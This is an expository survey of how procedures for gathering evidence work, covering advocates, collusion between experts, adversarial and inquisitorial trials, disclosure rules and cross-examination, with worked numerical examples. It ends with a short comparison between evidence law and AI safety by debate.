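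The opposite happens when evidence would settle the disagreement. In another of Stephenson's cases, an agency and a legislature agree that a chemical should be banned if it causes cancer and left alone if it doesn't, but when nobody knows, the agency wants a ban and the legislature doesn't. Suppose the chances are even, and the agency counts an unregulated carcinogen as a loss of 10 and a needless ban as a loss of 2. If the agency could decide alone, it would ban the chemical without further study, for an expected loss of 1. If the legislature will block any ban that lacks proof, the agency's expected loss without research is 5, so it has five times as much reason to investigate. Stephenson concludes that a judge who reviews the evidence may want an investigator who shares the judge's ultimate goals but disagrees about what to do under uncertainty.

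Two partisans can also discourage each other from searching for evidence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, study experts who pay for evidence and can then hide it. The more one expert searches, the less the others do, because each expects the others' evidence to make some of its own unnecessary, as when disclosure is costly. As a result, the judge may prefer to hear only one biased expert, even when another with the opposite bias is available. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the judge can avoid this problem by committing in advance to payments that depend on the decision and are high enough to make both advocates search.

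A laboratory experiment in *Information Gatekeepers*, by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, supports part of this reasoning. Pairs of adversaries spent resources on public evidence to sway a decision. The theory predicts that when searching becomes more expensive for one side, that side gathers less evidence and its opponent gathers more. The subjects behaved much as the theory predicts, making mistakes about 15% of the time. Because the evidence was public, the experiment doesn't show what people do when they can hide unfavorable evidence.

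### Searching in turn

Dewatripont and Tirole's two advocates search at the same time and only once. In *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) noted that in many real procedures the advocates take turns. In most European countries, for instance, the spending ministries first make the case for larger budgets, and the finance ministry then looks for cuts.

To see why the order matters, suppose the energy advocates have two periods to search. Each fact exists with probability 0.6, and a search finds a fact that exists half the time. A search in the first period therefore succeeds with probability 0.3. If it fails, the fact is less likely to exist, so a second search succeeds with probability 0.21.

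If the advocate for nuclear power finds evidence in the first period, the advocate for coal can no longer win. Coal evidence can then only cancel the nuclear evidence and preserve the status quo. To keep the coal advocate searching, the government has to pay about 4.7K for the status quo. But the status quo also results when nobody finds anything, so an advocate can get this payment without searching. To make searching worthwhile, the government must therefore pay twice as much, 9.3K, for an outright win. Each advocate earns a surplus of about 3K.

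Beniers and colleagues show that the government can avoid this by having the advocates take turns. In the first period, the advocate for nuclear power searches for evidence, with a prize of 4.8K. The government then offers the coal advocate 3.3K, to be paid for keeping the status quo if there is nuclear evidence and for a move to coal if there is none. In either case, the coal advocate is paid only if it finds evidence, and neither advocate earns a surplus.

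The drawback is that each advocate now searches for one period instead of two, which lowers the chance of finding a given fact from 0.45 to 0.3. Allowing each side two periods, or four in all, brings the chance back to 0.45, but the decision takes twice as long and each advocate keeps a surplus of about 0.4K. This surplus remains because a prize large enough to justify a second, less promising search is more than enough to justify the first.

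Beniers and colleagues show that rewriting the contract after the first period to get both sides to search at once would backfire, because the advocates would put off their work until the better terms arrived. A government could instead bring in a third investigator under a new contract.

Taking turns can also reduce the amount of searching. Beniers and colleagues describe a model by Rotemberg and Saloner in which a firm leans towards making more of its existing product. Its sales department looks for reasons to introduce a new one. The production department looks for counter-arguments only if the sales department has found something, since otherwise the firm would stay with the existing product anyway.

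### When two advocates share their winnings

Dewatripont and Tirole's scheme relies on each advocate wanting to beat the other. In the energy example, two advocates who both search for a prize of 4.8K just break even. If the coal advocate agrees not to search, the nuclear advocate wins the prize 30% of the time instead of 21%, and makes a profit of about 0.43K that the two can split. The government then hears only about nuclear power. Like the single investigator, advocates who pool their winnings are reluctant to look for a second fact that might cancel the first. To prevent the agreement by raising the prize, the government would have to offer 8.3K, the amount a single investigator needs.

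The evidence in this example is hard, so an advocate who has found nothing can't pretend to have found something. Judges who can't assess technical evidence lack that protection. Stephenson describes a scientist who favours regulation and reports on a product's dangers to a more conservative policymaker. If the policymaker can't check the report, they will discount it for the scientist's bias, and a scientist who expects to be ignored has no reason to do the research.

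Gromb and Martimort (2007), in *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise*, ask how a judge should pay experts whose findings nobody else can check. Their experts have no stake in the decision and care only about money and effort. This removes the scientist's bias, but the experts can now skip the work and make up an answer.

### Paying experts only when something confirms the report

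Suppose an oil company has to decide whether to drill a well. There is a 50% chance of finding oil. A geologist can carry out a survey, which takes effort worth K and gives the right answer 80% of the time. The company can't tell whether a geologist did the survey, what it showed, or whether the report is honest. It can withhold payment but can't impose a fine.

With a single survey, Gromb and Martimort's formulas give the geologist 6.7K for a good report if the company drills and finds oil, nothing for a good report if the well is dry, and 3.3K for a bad report. A geologist who skips the survey can collect 3.3K by filing a bad report. Filing a good report instead pays 6.7K half the time, which averages about the same. So the company must leave an honest geologist with 3.3K after the cost of the survey, or the geologist will skip it.

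Now suppose drilling is worthwhile only if two surveys both give good results. If one geologist does both, the company has to pay the same for every pair of reports that leads it not to drill, because otherwise the geologist would file whichever of those pairs paid best.

Doubling the payments from the one-survey contract wouldn't make the geologist do both surveys. After a good first survey, the geologist puts the chance of oil at 80%. If the second survey is also good, the geologist still recommends drilling. If it is bad, the chance returns to 50%, where recommending drilling and advising against it pay equally well. Since the second survey never gives the geologist a reason to change the recommendation, they skip it. To get both surveys done, the company must leave the geologist a surplus of 20K, six times the surplus needed for one survey.

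The company may then settle for one survey and drill some wells that a second survey would have ruled out. As with Tirole's single investigator, a finding that contradicts an earlier one is useful to the judge but worth little to the person who has to look for it.

With two geologists, A and B, the company can check each report against the other. It pays each geologist 5.2K if both reports are good and the well produces oil, and 4.2K if both reports are bad. It pays nothing if the reports disagree or the well is dry. The company can also check a good report by drilling, but it can check a bad report only against the other geologist's, because it never learns whether there was oil if it doesn't drill.

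This makes guessing less attractive. A geologist who stays at home and files a bad report now gets paid only if the other survey is also bad, which happens half the time, so the expected pay from guessing falls from 3.3K to 2.1K. An honest geologist therefore needs a surplus of only 2.1K. The two geologists together cost the company 4.2K beyond the value of their work, compared with 20K for one who does both surveys.

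### Collusion between the experts

Rewarding agreement gives the geologists a reason to agree without doing any surveys. If both do this by filing bad reports, each receives 4.2K, twice the surplus from honest work. They don't need to talk to each other first. If A expects B to file a bad report every time, A's best response is to do the same, since neither is paid if they disagree. Economists call collusion between experts horizontal collusion, and this version happens before the experts gather any evidence.

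Gromb and Martimort's remedy is to give the geologists different contracts. B keeps the one described above. A gets nothing if both reports are bad and a token sum if A's is good and B's is bad, which is enough to break up an agreement to file two bad reports. A earns nearly all of the pay when B reports good news, getting 20.8K for a good report that oil confirms or 16.7K for a bad report. If B always reported good results without looking, A would do better by contradicting B. The company has to leave the two geologists a combined surplus of 10.4K, which is still about half of what a single geologist needs.

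Horizontal collusion can also happen after the surveys. Suppose A's survey is good and B's is bad. If they report honestly, their reports disagree and they earn nothing, but if both report bad surveys, they earn a total of 8.3K. The company wouldn't drill in either case. To prevent this collusion, it must pay the pair the same total for a disagreement as for two bad reports. But the threat of going unpaid after a disagreement discouraged guessing, so weakening it raises the combined surplus to 15.3K.

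In this example, two geologists still cost less than one, but that depends on how accurate the surveys are. With a 50% chance of oil, a single geologist costs less if each survey is right less than about 70% of the time.

### Collusion between an expert and the judge

The company can cheat as well. Suppose both surveys are bad and both geologists say so, which means the company owes them 8.3K in total. It could secretly offer A 5K to change the report to good. The reports would then disagree, and the contract would pay neither geologist. A would be 0.8K better off, the company would save 3.3K, and B would get nothing for an honest report. The company still wouldn't drill, so its decision would be no worse.

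To rule out this vertical collusion, the contract must pay each geologist for a bad report whatever the other geologist reports. The company can no longer check one bad report against another, and must leave each geologist a surplus of 3.3K, as it would if it had hired them for two unrelated surveys. Their combined surplus is 6.7K, well below the 20K for one geologist.

When both the geologists and the company can make side deals, both restrictions apply. The company has to pay each geologist the same amount whenever it decides not to drill, whatever they reported. In the example, each gets 16.7K if the company doesn't drill and 20.8K if it drills and finds oil.

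Under this contract, A's survey affects A's pay only if B's survey is good, because otherwise the company won't drill whatever A finds. The same is true for B. Each geologist is therefore as hard to motivate as the single geologist deciding whether to do a second survey, and needs a surplus of 16.7K. The single geologist needs that much for only one of the two surveys and 3.3K for the other. Two geologists now cost 33.3K, so the company does better to hire one.

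| Who does the two surveys | Possible collusion | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| One geologist | None | 20K |
| Two geologists | None | 4.2K |
| Two geologists | Between the geologists, before the surveys | 10.4K |
| Two geologists | Between the geologists, after the surveys | 15.3K |
| Two geologists | Between a geologist and the company | 6.7K |
| Two geologists | Between the geologists after the surveys, and with the company | 33.3K |

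When a company hires only one geologist, there is no second expert for the company to cheat or for the geologist to conspire with. The contract also pays the same for every report that leads the company not to drill, so nobody could gain by changing one such report into another.

Gromb and Martimort think that giving the experts a stake in the project would change the incentives but not these broad conclusions. An expert who wants the project to go ahead would need less pay to look for good news and more to look for bad news.

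### What public reporting changes

The company can bribe A to change a report only if it can keep B and everyone else from seeing the original. Gromb and Martimort therefore treat vertical collusion as a problem for judges who can't commit to publishing what experts tell them. Publishing the reports also lets a judge pay experts according to whether they agree, because the experts don't have to take the judge's word for what the others said.

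Publication doesn't prevent the experts from coordinating. In the drilling example, if both kinds of collusion are possible, publishing the reports reduces the combined surplus from 33.3K to 15.3K, and two geologists are again cheaper than one. If the surveys were right only 60% of the time, publication alone wouldn't be enough, since two geologists who could still coordinate would cost 42K, compared with 35K for one.

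Keeping the geologists apart reduces the surplus more than publication does. In the original example, it brings the surplus down to 6.7K without any publication, and doing both brings it down to 4.2K. A company that can take only one of these precautions should therefore keep the geologists apart, although that may be harder than publishing two reports.

Vaccari (2022), in *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, also finds a role for openness when experts can plan together. In that model, the experts know the facts and can discuss their strategies before anyone consults them, and the effort they spend on influencing the decision hurts everyone. Vaccari shows that under these conditions, only a procedure called public advocacy gives every member of the organization what they would get if everybody knew the facts.

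Gromb and Martimort's case for a single expert depends on the company never learning whether a well it decided not to drill would have produced oil. Suppose a neighbouring company sometimes drills in the same place. The company can then pay each geologist according to whether the outcome confirms their own report, regardless of the other's report. Neither the geologists nor the company can gain from a side deal, and two geologists need a combined surplus of only 3.3K, compared with 10K for one. In theory, any chance of learning the truth is enough, but the payments have to grow as the chance shrinks. If the company learns the truth about one undrilled well in ten, it has to pay about 33K for each unfavourable report that turns out to be right.

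The company could create this chance by occasionally drilling where the surveys were unfavorable. The geologists couldn't defeat this by colluding with each other. But if the company can make side deals with the geologists, the threat isn't credible, because when it is time to drill, the company would rather make a deal than pay for a well it expects to be dry.

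## The courtroom: party-led trials, judge-led inquiry and rules against hiding evidence

A court can't rerun the accident or the crime the way an oil company can drill a well to check its geologists, so it depends much more on the procedure that brings out the evidence. In an adversarial trial, the parties' lawyers find the evidence and question the witnesses, and a judge or jury who knew little about the case beforehand chooses between two one-sided accounts. In an inquisitorial trial, the judge leads the questioning.

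Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, describes how judges in continental Europe question witnesses. The judge starts with a file that summarises what each potential witness knows. Witnesses first tell their story in their own words, then the judge questions them, and the parties may ask about anything the judge has missed. The witnesses belong to the court rather than to either side, and a lawyer who coaches them comes close to committing a crime.

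Real legal systems mix party-led and judge-led procedure. Cavallini and Cirillo point out in *Reducing Disparities in Civil Procedure Systems* that in continental civil cases only the parties can introduce facts, and the judge has little power to order particular evidence. American judges, meanwhile, increasingly manage their cases. Economists and psychologists have mostly compared pure versions of the two procedures, which makes their results clearer but harder to apply.

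### Who should have to prove the case

One argument for leaving the evidence to the parties is that the judge can learn from what they fail to prove. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares a judge who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. Shin finds that hearing the parties is better even if the lone judge is as well informed as the parties are on average, because a judge who hears them can assign the burden of proof.

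Suppose a patient accuses a hospital of a mistake, and the accusation is equally likely to be true or false. The hospital has a 90% chance of holding proof of what happened, and the patient has a 10% chance. Each shows proof only if it helps their case. If neither side shows proof, the accusation is probably true, because the hospital could usually have disproved a false one. A judge who then rules for the patient is wrong only when the accusation is false and the hospital has no proof, which happens 5% of the time. A judge who investigates alone, with a 50% chance of finding the proof, has to guess in the other half of cases and is wrong 25% of the time overall.

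Shin (1996), in a working paper of the same name, attributes this result to increasing returns to a party's information. In the hospital example, raising the hospital's chance of having proof from 80% to 90% cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%. Lowering the patient's chance from 20% to 10% adds no errors, because the patient wins when nobody proves anything. The judge therefore benefits when one party knows a lot and the other knows little. If each had a 50% chance, the two procedures would do equally well in this example.

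The judge has to know which party is better informed. If the judge makes the patient prove the accusation, the error rate rises from 5% to 45%. Courts usually put the burden on whoever brings the claim, who may well have less access to the evidence.

### What a naive jury learns from two biased searches

A jury that doesn't consider what each side left out can still reach the right answer if finding evidence is costly. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) describes a 1996 model by Froeb and Kobayashi in which the evidence consists of coin flips. The coin lands heads with probability p, which the plaintiff and defendant know but the jury doesn't. The plaintiff wants the jury's estimate of p to be high and reports only heads, while the defendant wants it to be low and reports only tails. The jury treats the reported flips as a random sample.

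Write H for the number of heads reported, T for the number of tails, and c for the cost of a flip as a share of the amount at stake. Getting one more head costs c ÷ p on average, and getting one more tail costs c ÷ (1 − p). Each party keeps flipping until one more favourable result would move the jury by just enough to cover its cost:

T ÷ (H + T)² = c ÷ p

H ÷ (H + T)² = c ÷ (1 − p)

Dividing the second line by the first gives H ÷ T = p ÷ (1 − p), so the jury's estimate, H ÷ (H + T), equals p.

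For example, if p is 0.8 and a flip costs 0.8% of the stake, each party flips the coin about 20 times. The plaintiff reports 16 heads and hides about four tails, while the defendant reports four tails and hides about 16 heads. The jury sees 16 heads and four tails, and correctly estimates p at 0.8. The effects of their selective reporting cancel out because the two parties search equally hard.

Froeb and Kobayashi found that this also works with a biased jury. If the jury starts out as if it had already seen two tails, the defendant finds it worthwhile to report only two more tails, and the jury again ends up at 80%. But Botelho notes that Farmer and Pecorino (2000) reached a different result for a jury that misjudges the evidence itself. If the jury gives each head half the weight of a tail, the parties still report four heads for every tail, and the jury estimates 67%.

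Unequal resources have a similar effect. If each flip costs the plaintiff twice as much as it costs the defendant, the plaintiff reports only two heads for every tail, and the estimate is again 67%. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that party-led trials achieve any given level of justice at a lower social cost. But they think judge-led trials may still be better, because the state can control spending on investigation, which in party-led trials depends mainly on each party's wealth.

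### The most extreme evidence or the average

*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares two ways of estimating a disputed quantity. In a party-led trial, the judge works from the most favourable evidence each side can produce. In an idealised judge-led inquiry, the judge takes the average of a neutral sample. The parties know more but the inquiry is impartial, and neither method is always better.

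Suppose a building dispute is about a repair that really costs £50,000, and there are ten independent estimates of the cost. The plaintiff shows the judge the highest estimate, the defendant shows the lowest, and the judge takes the midpoint. A neutral investigator would average all ten.

| How the estimates vary | Typical error of the average | Typical error of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from £40,000 to £60,000, all equally likely | £1,800 | £1,200 |
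| 80% are exactly right, 10% are £10,000 too high and 10% are £10,000 too low | £1,400 | £3,500 |

In the first case, the highest and lowest estimates are usually close to the limits of the range, so their midpoint is close to the true cost. In the second, a single bad estimate can mislead the judge. If nine surveyors say £50,000 and one says £60,000, the average is £51,000 but the midpoint is £55,000.

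Gathering more evidence improves the average, but it may not improve the midpoint if the evidence is lopsided, as with Cao and Sun's few 9s and many 4s.

Parties also choose how to interpret the evidence. In *Adversarial Decision Making*, Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) study parties who each offer an explanation of the same evidence. In their model, a more extreme explanation is less likely to win but gains the party more if it does. They find that the court's decisions are biased towards the party with the less likely and more extreme explanation. The bias disappears as the evidence grows or the court gets better at telling which explanation fits.

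### Who searches hardest

In the coin model, two biased searches lead to the truth because the parties search equally hard. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested how hard people search. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a case about a man who stabbed a friend with a piece of glass after the friend knocked him down. The students had to establish whether this was self-defence.

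Half the students were partisans, who believed their earnings depended partly on winning. The other half were neutral and had instructions to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers told each student whether the opposing lawyer was partisan or neutral. The students had five chances to buy facts with points they wanted to keep, and each new fact required more points than the last. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought favoured the student's side.

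| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Facts bought by partisans facing partisans | Facts bought by neutrals facing neutrals |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.5 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 19.6 | 21.6 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 23.5 |

Partisan students bought significantly more facts than neutral students only when most of the facts were unfavourable to their side. When choosing which facts to show the judge, neutral students passed on almost the same mix they had found, but partisans left out nearly everything unfavourable.

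Lind and colleagues then combined the choices of opposing students to see what a judge would have learned. Two neutral students gave the judge an accurate picture of the facts they had found. Two partisans did the same when the facts were evenly balanced, but when only 25% favoured one side, that side supplied about 36% of the evidence the judge saw.

The difference in effort is enough to explain this. Partisans with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts, a quarter of them favourable, which gave them about seven to show. Their opponents bought 17, three-quarters of them favourable, which gave them about 13. About 35% of the facts the judge saw therefore favoured the weaker case. If both sides had bought 20 facts, they would have had five and 15 to show, and the judge would have seen the true proportion of 25%.

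Whether this tilt is a fault depends on how representative the early evidence is. If one side looks weak only because the early evidence was unrepresentative by chance, that side's harder search helps to correct the false impression, which a neutral investigator would pass on to the judge. But if the side really is weak, its extra effort makes the case look closer than it is.

When a partisan faced a neutral lawyer, the evidence the judge saw consistently favoured the partisan's side. An even split became 60–40, and a side with 25% of the facts supplied about 33% of the evidence presented. When the facts were balanced, giving only one side an advocate therefore distorted the evidence, while two advocates or none would have presented it accurately. The judge saw about the same number of different facts in every arrangement, between 18 and 20 on average.

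Partisans also showed slightly more unfavourable evidence when they faced another partisan. Lind and colleagues suggest that strong motivation led them to mistake some unfavourable facts for favourable ones. Diamond and Zeisel's alternative explanation, in *Book Review*, is that a lawyer who expects the other side to reveal a damaging fact may prefer to mention it first, as defence lawyers often do with a client's criminal record.

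### Objections to the experiments

In a review of Thibaut and Walker's 1975 book, which collects this experiment and related ones, Diamond and Zeisel object that each student had only one case. An overworked public defender has many, and may respond to bad early evidence by seeking a plea bargain and spending the time on a case that looks winnable. If so, the side with the weaker case would search less than its opponent, and the evidence would be skewed toward the stronger side instead of the weaker one. Diamond and Zeisel attribute the problem to the experiment's design, not to laboratory methods, and suggest giving each subject several cases at once.

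Diamond and Zeisel mainly object that the experiments compared extremes that hardly exist. Prosecution and defence oppose each other in European criminal courts too, and lawyers in both systems suggest most of the evidence. In some experiments, the judge learned everything by questioning the parties and stopped when satisfied, which Diamond and Zeisel call a parody of the real procedure. They also doubt that college students can represent the public when researchers ask which procedure people find fair.

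Lind and colleagues had already conceded part of this, describing their procedures as pure types and saying that the results apply to a real legal system only so far as it resembles one of them. The wider programme also included students in England, France and Germany, who preferred the adversarial procedure just as the Americans did. Diamond and Zeisel found this agreement impressive, but it isn't evidence that the procedure is accurate.

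Damaska points out that researchers can hardly measure the accuracy of real verdicts, because they have no independent record of the truth to compare them with. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers can write the facts of the case themselves.

A 1972 experiment by Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested whether opposed advocates can counteract a judge's prejudice. Half the subjects first read a series of cases suggesting that the defendant's kind of conduct was usually unlawful. All the subjects then heard 25 facts for each side, either from one presenter or from two opposed ones. The earlier cases influenced verdicts more when one person presented everything. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what partisans tell them but accept a neutral presenter's account less critically. The subjects also gave more weight to whoever spoke last.

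### When the decisive fact stays hidden

The law students could always buy facts. Block and colleagues (2000) instead studied cases in which the party who deserved to lose held a damaging fact that the other side might not know about. In the party-led version, the parties controlled the questioning and the judge stayed passive until the decision. In the judge-led version, the judge did the questioning and the parties were only witnesses.

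The judge-led procedure revealed more and produced more accurate decisions when the party in the right had no idea what the other was hiding, but the party-led procedure did better when that party had a clue to the hidden fact. An opponent has a strong incentive to expose a damaging fact, but must suspect it exists to ask the right question.

Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, looked at cases in which the decisive fact never came out. A judge who reasons as in Shin's model should do well here by asking which party could have proved its case. The subjects didn't reason this way, and the judge-led procedure was more accurate in these cases. In party-led proceedings, the subjects were more inclined to split the money equally. Dewatripont and Tirole's theory had led researchers to expect such compromises, but an equal split makes little use of what can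 be inferred from the parties' silence.

### How a lawyer's interview can change testimony

A partisan lawyer can also change the evidence without hiding or forging anything. In *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, Sheppard and Vidmar (1980) ran two studies in which psychology students (52 in the first, 51 in the second) watched a film of a fight and testified about it a week later. Before the testimony, another student playing either a partisan or a neutral lawyer interviewed each witness.

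In both studies, witnesses interviewed by a partisan lawyer slanted their testimony towards that lawyer's client. The slant also influenced people who judged the case from the testimony without knowing about the interviews. But partisan lawyers who scored low on Machiavellianism, a measure of willingness to manipulate others, often got testimony that hurt their own clients.

Sheppard and Vidmar think trained lawyers would have a stronger effect than students, although real trials may have safeguards that the studies lacked. The result helps explain why continental courts discourage lawyers from preparing witnesses. A second advocate may not be able to undo a lawyer's influence on a witness, because the witness's original account may no longer exist. Interviews by lawyers don't change hard evidence such as the surveyor's report.

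### What the contest costs

Two opposed advocates can spend much of the amount in dispute on searching for evidence, hiring experts and arguing. In the coin example, the jury's estimate is accurate, but each side spends 16% of the stake, which adds up to about a third.

In a laboratory game in Lausanne, 234 students played doctors and patients in pairs. A doctor could pay to take care, which made harm less likely. If harm occurred, both players chose how much to spend on a lawsuit over damages of 100. The party in the right won unless the other side outspent them by at least 20 in the party-led version or 70 in the judge-led version. This margin represented the judge's role.

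Players spent an average of 40.6 each with the larger head start and 53.1 with the smaller one. Both averages were higher than the theory predicted, which was 15 and 40 respectively. When players could first try to settle, 51% of cases settled in the party-led version and 43.5% in the judge-led one. Players who failed to settle then spent even more in court, averaging 74.6 in the party-led version and 50.9 in the judge-led one.

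Doctors took care 56% of the time in the judge-led version without settlement and 45% in the party-led one, but the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for the cost of care. Deserving parties also won more often in the judge-led version. The head start largely guaranteed this, so the game doesn't show whether judges are good at identifying who is in the right. It is more useful as evidence of how people's spending changes when money has less influence on the verdict.

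### Paying for false testimony

Some of this spending may go toward distorting the facts. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, study a plaintiff and a defendant who both know the true damages and can pay to misstate them. An expert witness, for example, may charge more for testimony that is further from the truth. Each party pays a fixed fee to testify, plus ½d² for a distortion of size d.

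Suppose a judge hears only the plaintiff, and each extra pound claimed raises the award by a pound. The plaintiff exaggerates until one more pound of exaggeration costs a pound, which in this example happens at £1,000. The judge expects this and subtracts £1,000, so the award is correct, but the plaintiff has wasted £500 on the exaggeration. An honest plaintiff would do worse, because the judge would subtract £1,000 anyway.

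If the judge hears both parties and takes the average, each pound of distortion moves the award by only 50p. Each party then distorts by £500, in opposite directions, so the average is correct even if the judge makes no allowance for the distortion. The two distortions cost £250 in total, half as much as the plaintiff's distortion costs when only the plaintiff is heard. But there are now two fees, so hearing both parties is cheaper only if the fee is below £250.

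In the party-led version, the parties decide whether to testify. Suppose the judge would award £50,000 without any testimony, and testifying costs £2,000. If the true damages are £51,000, neither party testifies, because the plaintiff would pay £2,000 to gain £1,000. The award is then £1,000 too low. If the damages are about £53,100, the plaintiff testifies and claims £54,000, the defendant stays silent, and the judge works out the true amount. In this model's equilibrium, the two parties never both testify.

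Emons and Fluet find that a judge who decides whom to hear does better when accuracy matters very little, because the judge can refuse all testimony, or when it matters a great deal, because the judge can require testimony in every case. When accuracy matters moderately, leaving the choice to the parties can be better, because they testify only when the default award is far enough from the truth. Emons and Fluet suggest that a judge could do best by choosing among all these options, including letting the parties decide.

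Their judge knows exactly how much lying costs and corrects for it, and so is never deceived. In Vaccari's contest between Ann and Ben, the judge sometimes rules for the wrong party. The case for tolerating a little costly falsification therefore depends on whether the judge can estimate well how much each party will falsify.

### Compulsory discovery

Legal systems use rules as well as rivalry between the parties to get evidence disclosed. In American civil cases, discovery lets each side demand documents and sworn answers from the other before trial, including material that hurts the side that provides it. A party that refuses a court's order may have to pay the other side's costs, lose the right to use certain evidence, or even lose the case. These penalties discourage parties from withholding relevant documents that an opponent has requested. Kartik and colleagues' model predicts that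 a penalty for concealment can also make each rival disclose more because the other may reveal something.

The experiment by Block and colleagues supports part of the case for discovery. Party-led questioning did poorly when one side knew nothing about the hidden fact and well when that side had a clue, and discovery can provide such clues. However, the experimenters supplied the clue. In a real case, the party with the damaging document partly controls the search for it, and may answer a request narrowly or bury the document among thousands of others.

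Discovery allows a party to request evidence but doesn't give that party a reason to do so. Two companies whose drugs share a side effect could sue each other without either requesting the studies that would prove it. They could also settle and keep what they had learned from each other confidential.

### The prosecution's duty to disclose

In criminal cases, the police and prosecution usually have far more investigative power than the defendant. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), John Brady admitted taking part in a crime but said his companion had killed the victim. The prosecution withheld a statement in which the companion admitted the killing. The US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors violate the defendant's rights if they withhold favourable evidence that the defence has requested and that is material to guilt or punishment, even if they act in good faith.

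Later rulings extended the duty to evidence that the defence hasn't asked for, and defined evidence as material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. The prosecutor is therefore still an advocate but must give the defence some of the best evidence against the prosecution's own case. Lind and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in their experiment, where a partly neutral prosecutor faced a partisan defence lawyer. The evidence tilted towards the defence, which they thought might suit a society that wants to favour defendants.

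The main penalty for breaking the Brady rule is that a court may overturn the conviction. This can happen only if someone discovers the concealment, and a prosecutor who would have lost the case by disclosing the evidence may have little to lose by hiding it. Individual prosecutors seldom face personal consequences, since American law largely protects them from being sued for damages over how they conduct a case. They also have to judge before the trial whether evidence is material, while trying to win the case.

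Some officials clearly break the rule against hiding evidence. In 2020, the National Registry of Exonerations, an American database of people cleared after a conviction, reported that officials had concealed evidence favourable to the defendant in 44% of the 2,400 cases it examined. This figure doesn't measure how much concealment the rule prevents, because the database leaves out cases where a prosecutor discloses a document and the jury acquits.

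### Missing and destroyed evidence

A court can also tell a jury that it may assume missing evidence was unfavourable to the party that failed to produce it. Lawyers call this assumption an adverse inference. It lets the jury treat missing evidence as a sceptical judge would, so withholding a document can hurt a party's case even if nobody ever finds it.

Juries may need this help. Without repeated feedback, many of Jin and colleagues' subjects were too trusting of silence, and a jury hearing one case doesn't get that feedback. The experiment didn't test whether a single instruction from a judge would work as well.

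An adverse inference, like any sceptical reading of silence, can hurt an honest party who has nothing to show. Another objection in criminal courts is that defendants may have a right to stay silent. Diamond and Zeisel note that continental courts could draw conclusions from a defendant's silence, while American juries were not entitled to. They add that nobody had found an effective way to keep such conclusions out of American jurors' minds.

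Destroying evidence, which lawyers call spoliation, is a form of tampering. A court may respond with a fine, an adverse inference or a ruling against the party responsible. Since 2015, the US federal rules have allowed a judge to tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. This protects a company that loses files by accident, but it requires the opponent to prove what the company intended.

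The penalty for destroying evidence may have to exceed the harm, because the court may not detect the destruction. Suppose a company will lose £1 million if it produces an email, and the court has a 20% chance of detecting that the email was destroyed. If the company only has to pay the same £1 million when caught, destroying the email reduces its expected loss to £200,000. To remove this advantage, the company would have to lose £5 million when caught. An adverse inference that only restores the likely verdict is therefore a weak deterrent when destruction is hard to detect.

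### Penalties for lying

In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested how penalties affected people who could lie freely. Subjects had 60 seconds to answer each multiple-choice maths problem, earning 50 cents for a right answer and losing 50 cents for a wrong one. Before these listeners answered, two other subjects, acting as experts, saw the solution and each recommended an answer. One expert gained if the listeners were right and the other if they were wrong, but the listeners didn't know which was which.

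The listeners did better than subjects who worked alone, although in theory they should have ignored both experts. They did better because the experts told the truth often enough that agreement between them was a useful sign. When Boudreau and McCubbins added a penalty for lying or a threat to check the experts' statements, the experts generally became more truthful and the listeners' answers improved further. Small penalties could work as well as large ones, and adding a small penalty made the threat of checking much more effective.

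When the experts could exchange reasons, the listeners improved even though the experts always gave conflicting answers. The reasons evidently helped the listeners work out which answer was right. This is easier with a maths problem, where a listener can follow an argument and check it, than with a witness's memory or a disputed document. Colluding experts could also exploit the listeners' trust in answers that experts agree on by recommending the same wrong one.

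### Cross-examination

In common-law trials, lawyers can question the other side's witnesses directly, which makes concealment riskier because an opponent can expose it. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, warn that this questioning can make decisions worse if the witness's own lawyer can't ask further questions afterwards.

Suppose 100 plaintiffs present evidence good enough to win. Seventy of them deserve to, and the other 30 have hidden a document that would defeat their claims. Without cross-examination, the judge finds for all 100 and makes 30 mistakes. The defendants' lawyers want as many plaintiffs as possible to look dishonest, so they choose questions that trip up all 30 dishonest plaintiffs and 30 of the honest ones. Since a plaintiff who stumbles is as likely to be honest as not, the judge finds the claim unproven. The judge still makes 30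 mistakes, but they are now all against honest plaintiffs.

Fluet and Lanzi find that cross-examination also discourages people from looking for evidence. In the example, a plaintiff with good evidence wins only 40% of the time instead of every time, so the plaintiff has less reason to look for it. If the parties gather less evidence, decisions get worse overall.

Letting the plaintiffs' lawyers ask follow-up questions reduces the number of mistakes. For example, if they restore the credibility of 20 honest plaintiffs and 10 dishonest ones, the judge makes 20 mistakes instead of 30. The parties may still gather less evidence than they would without cross-examination, so the overall effect depends on whether the better questioning makes up for the lost evidence. In some legal systems the judge asks the follow-up questions, which combines party-led and judge-led procedure.

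### Evidence rules and AI debate

Courts also exclude some evidence that is true and relevant. *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* compares the rules of evidence with debate between AI systems, because in both, opposed parties try to persuade a fallible human making a high-stakes decision. US federal courts normally admit relevant evidence, but a judge may exclude it if the danger of misleading or prejudicing the jury substantially outweighs its value. The rules also limit evidence about a person's character, statements made outside court, and attacks on a witness's credibility that rely on past convictions or religious beliefs.

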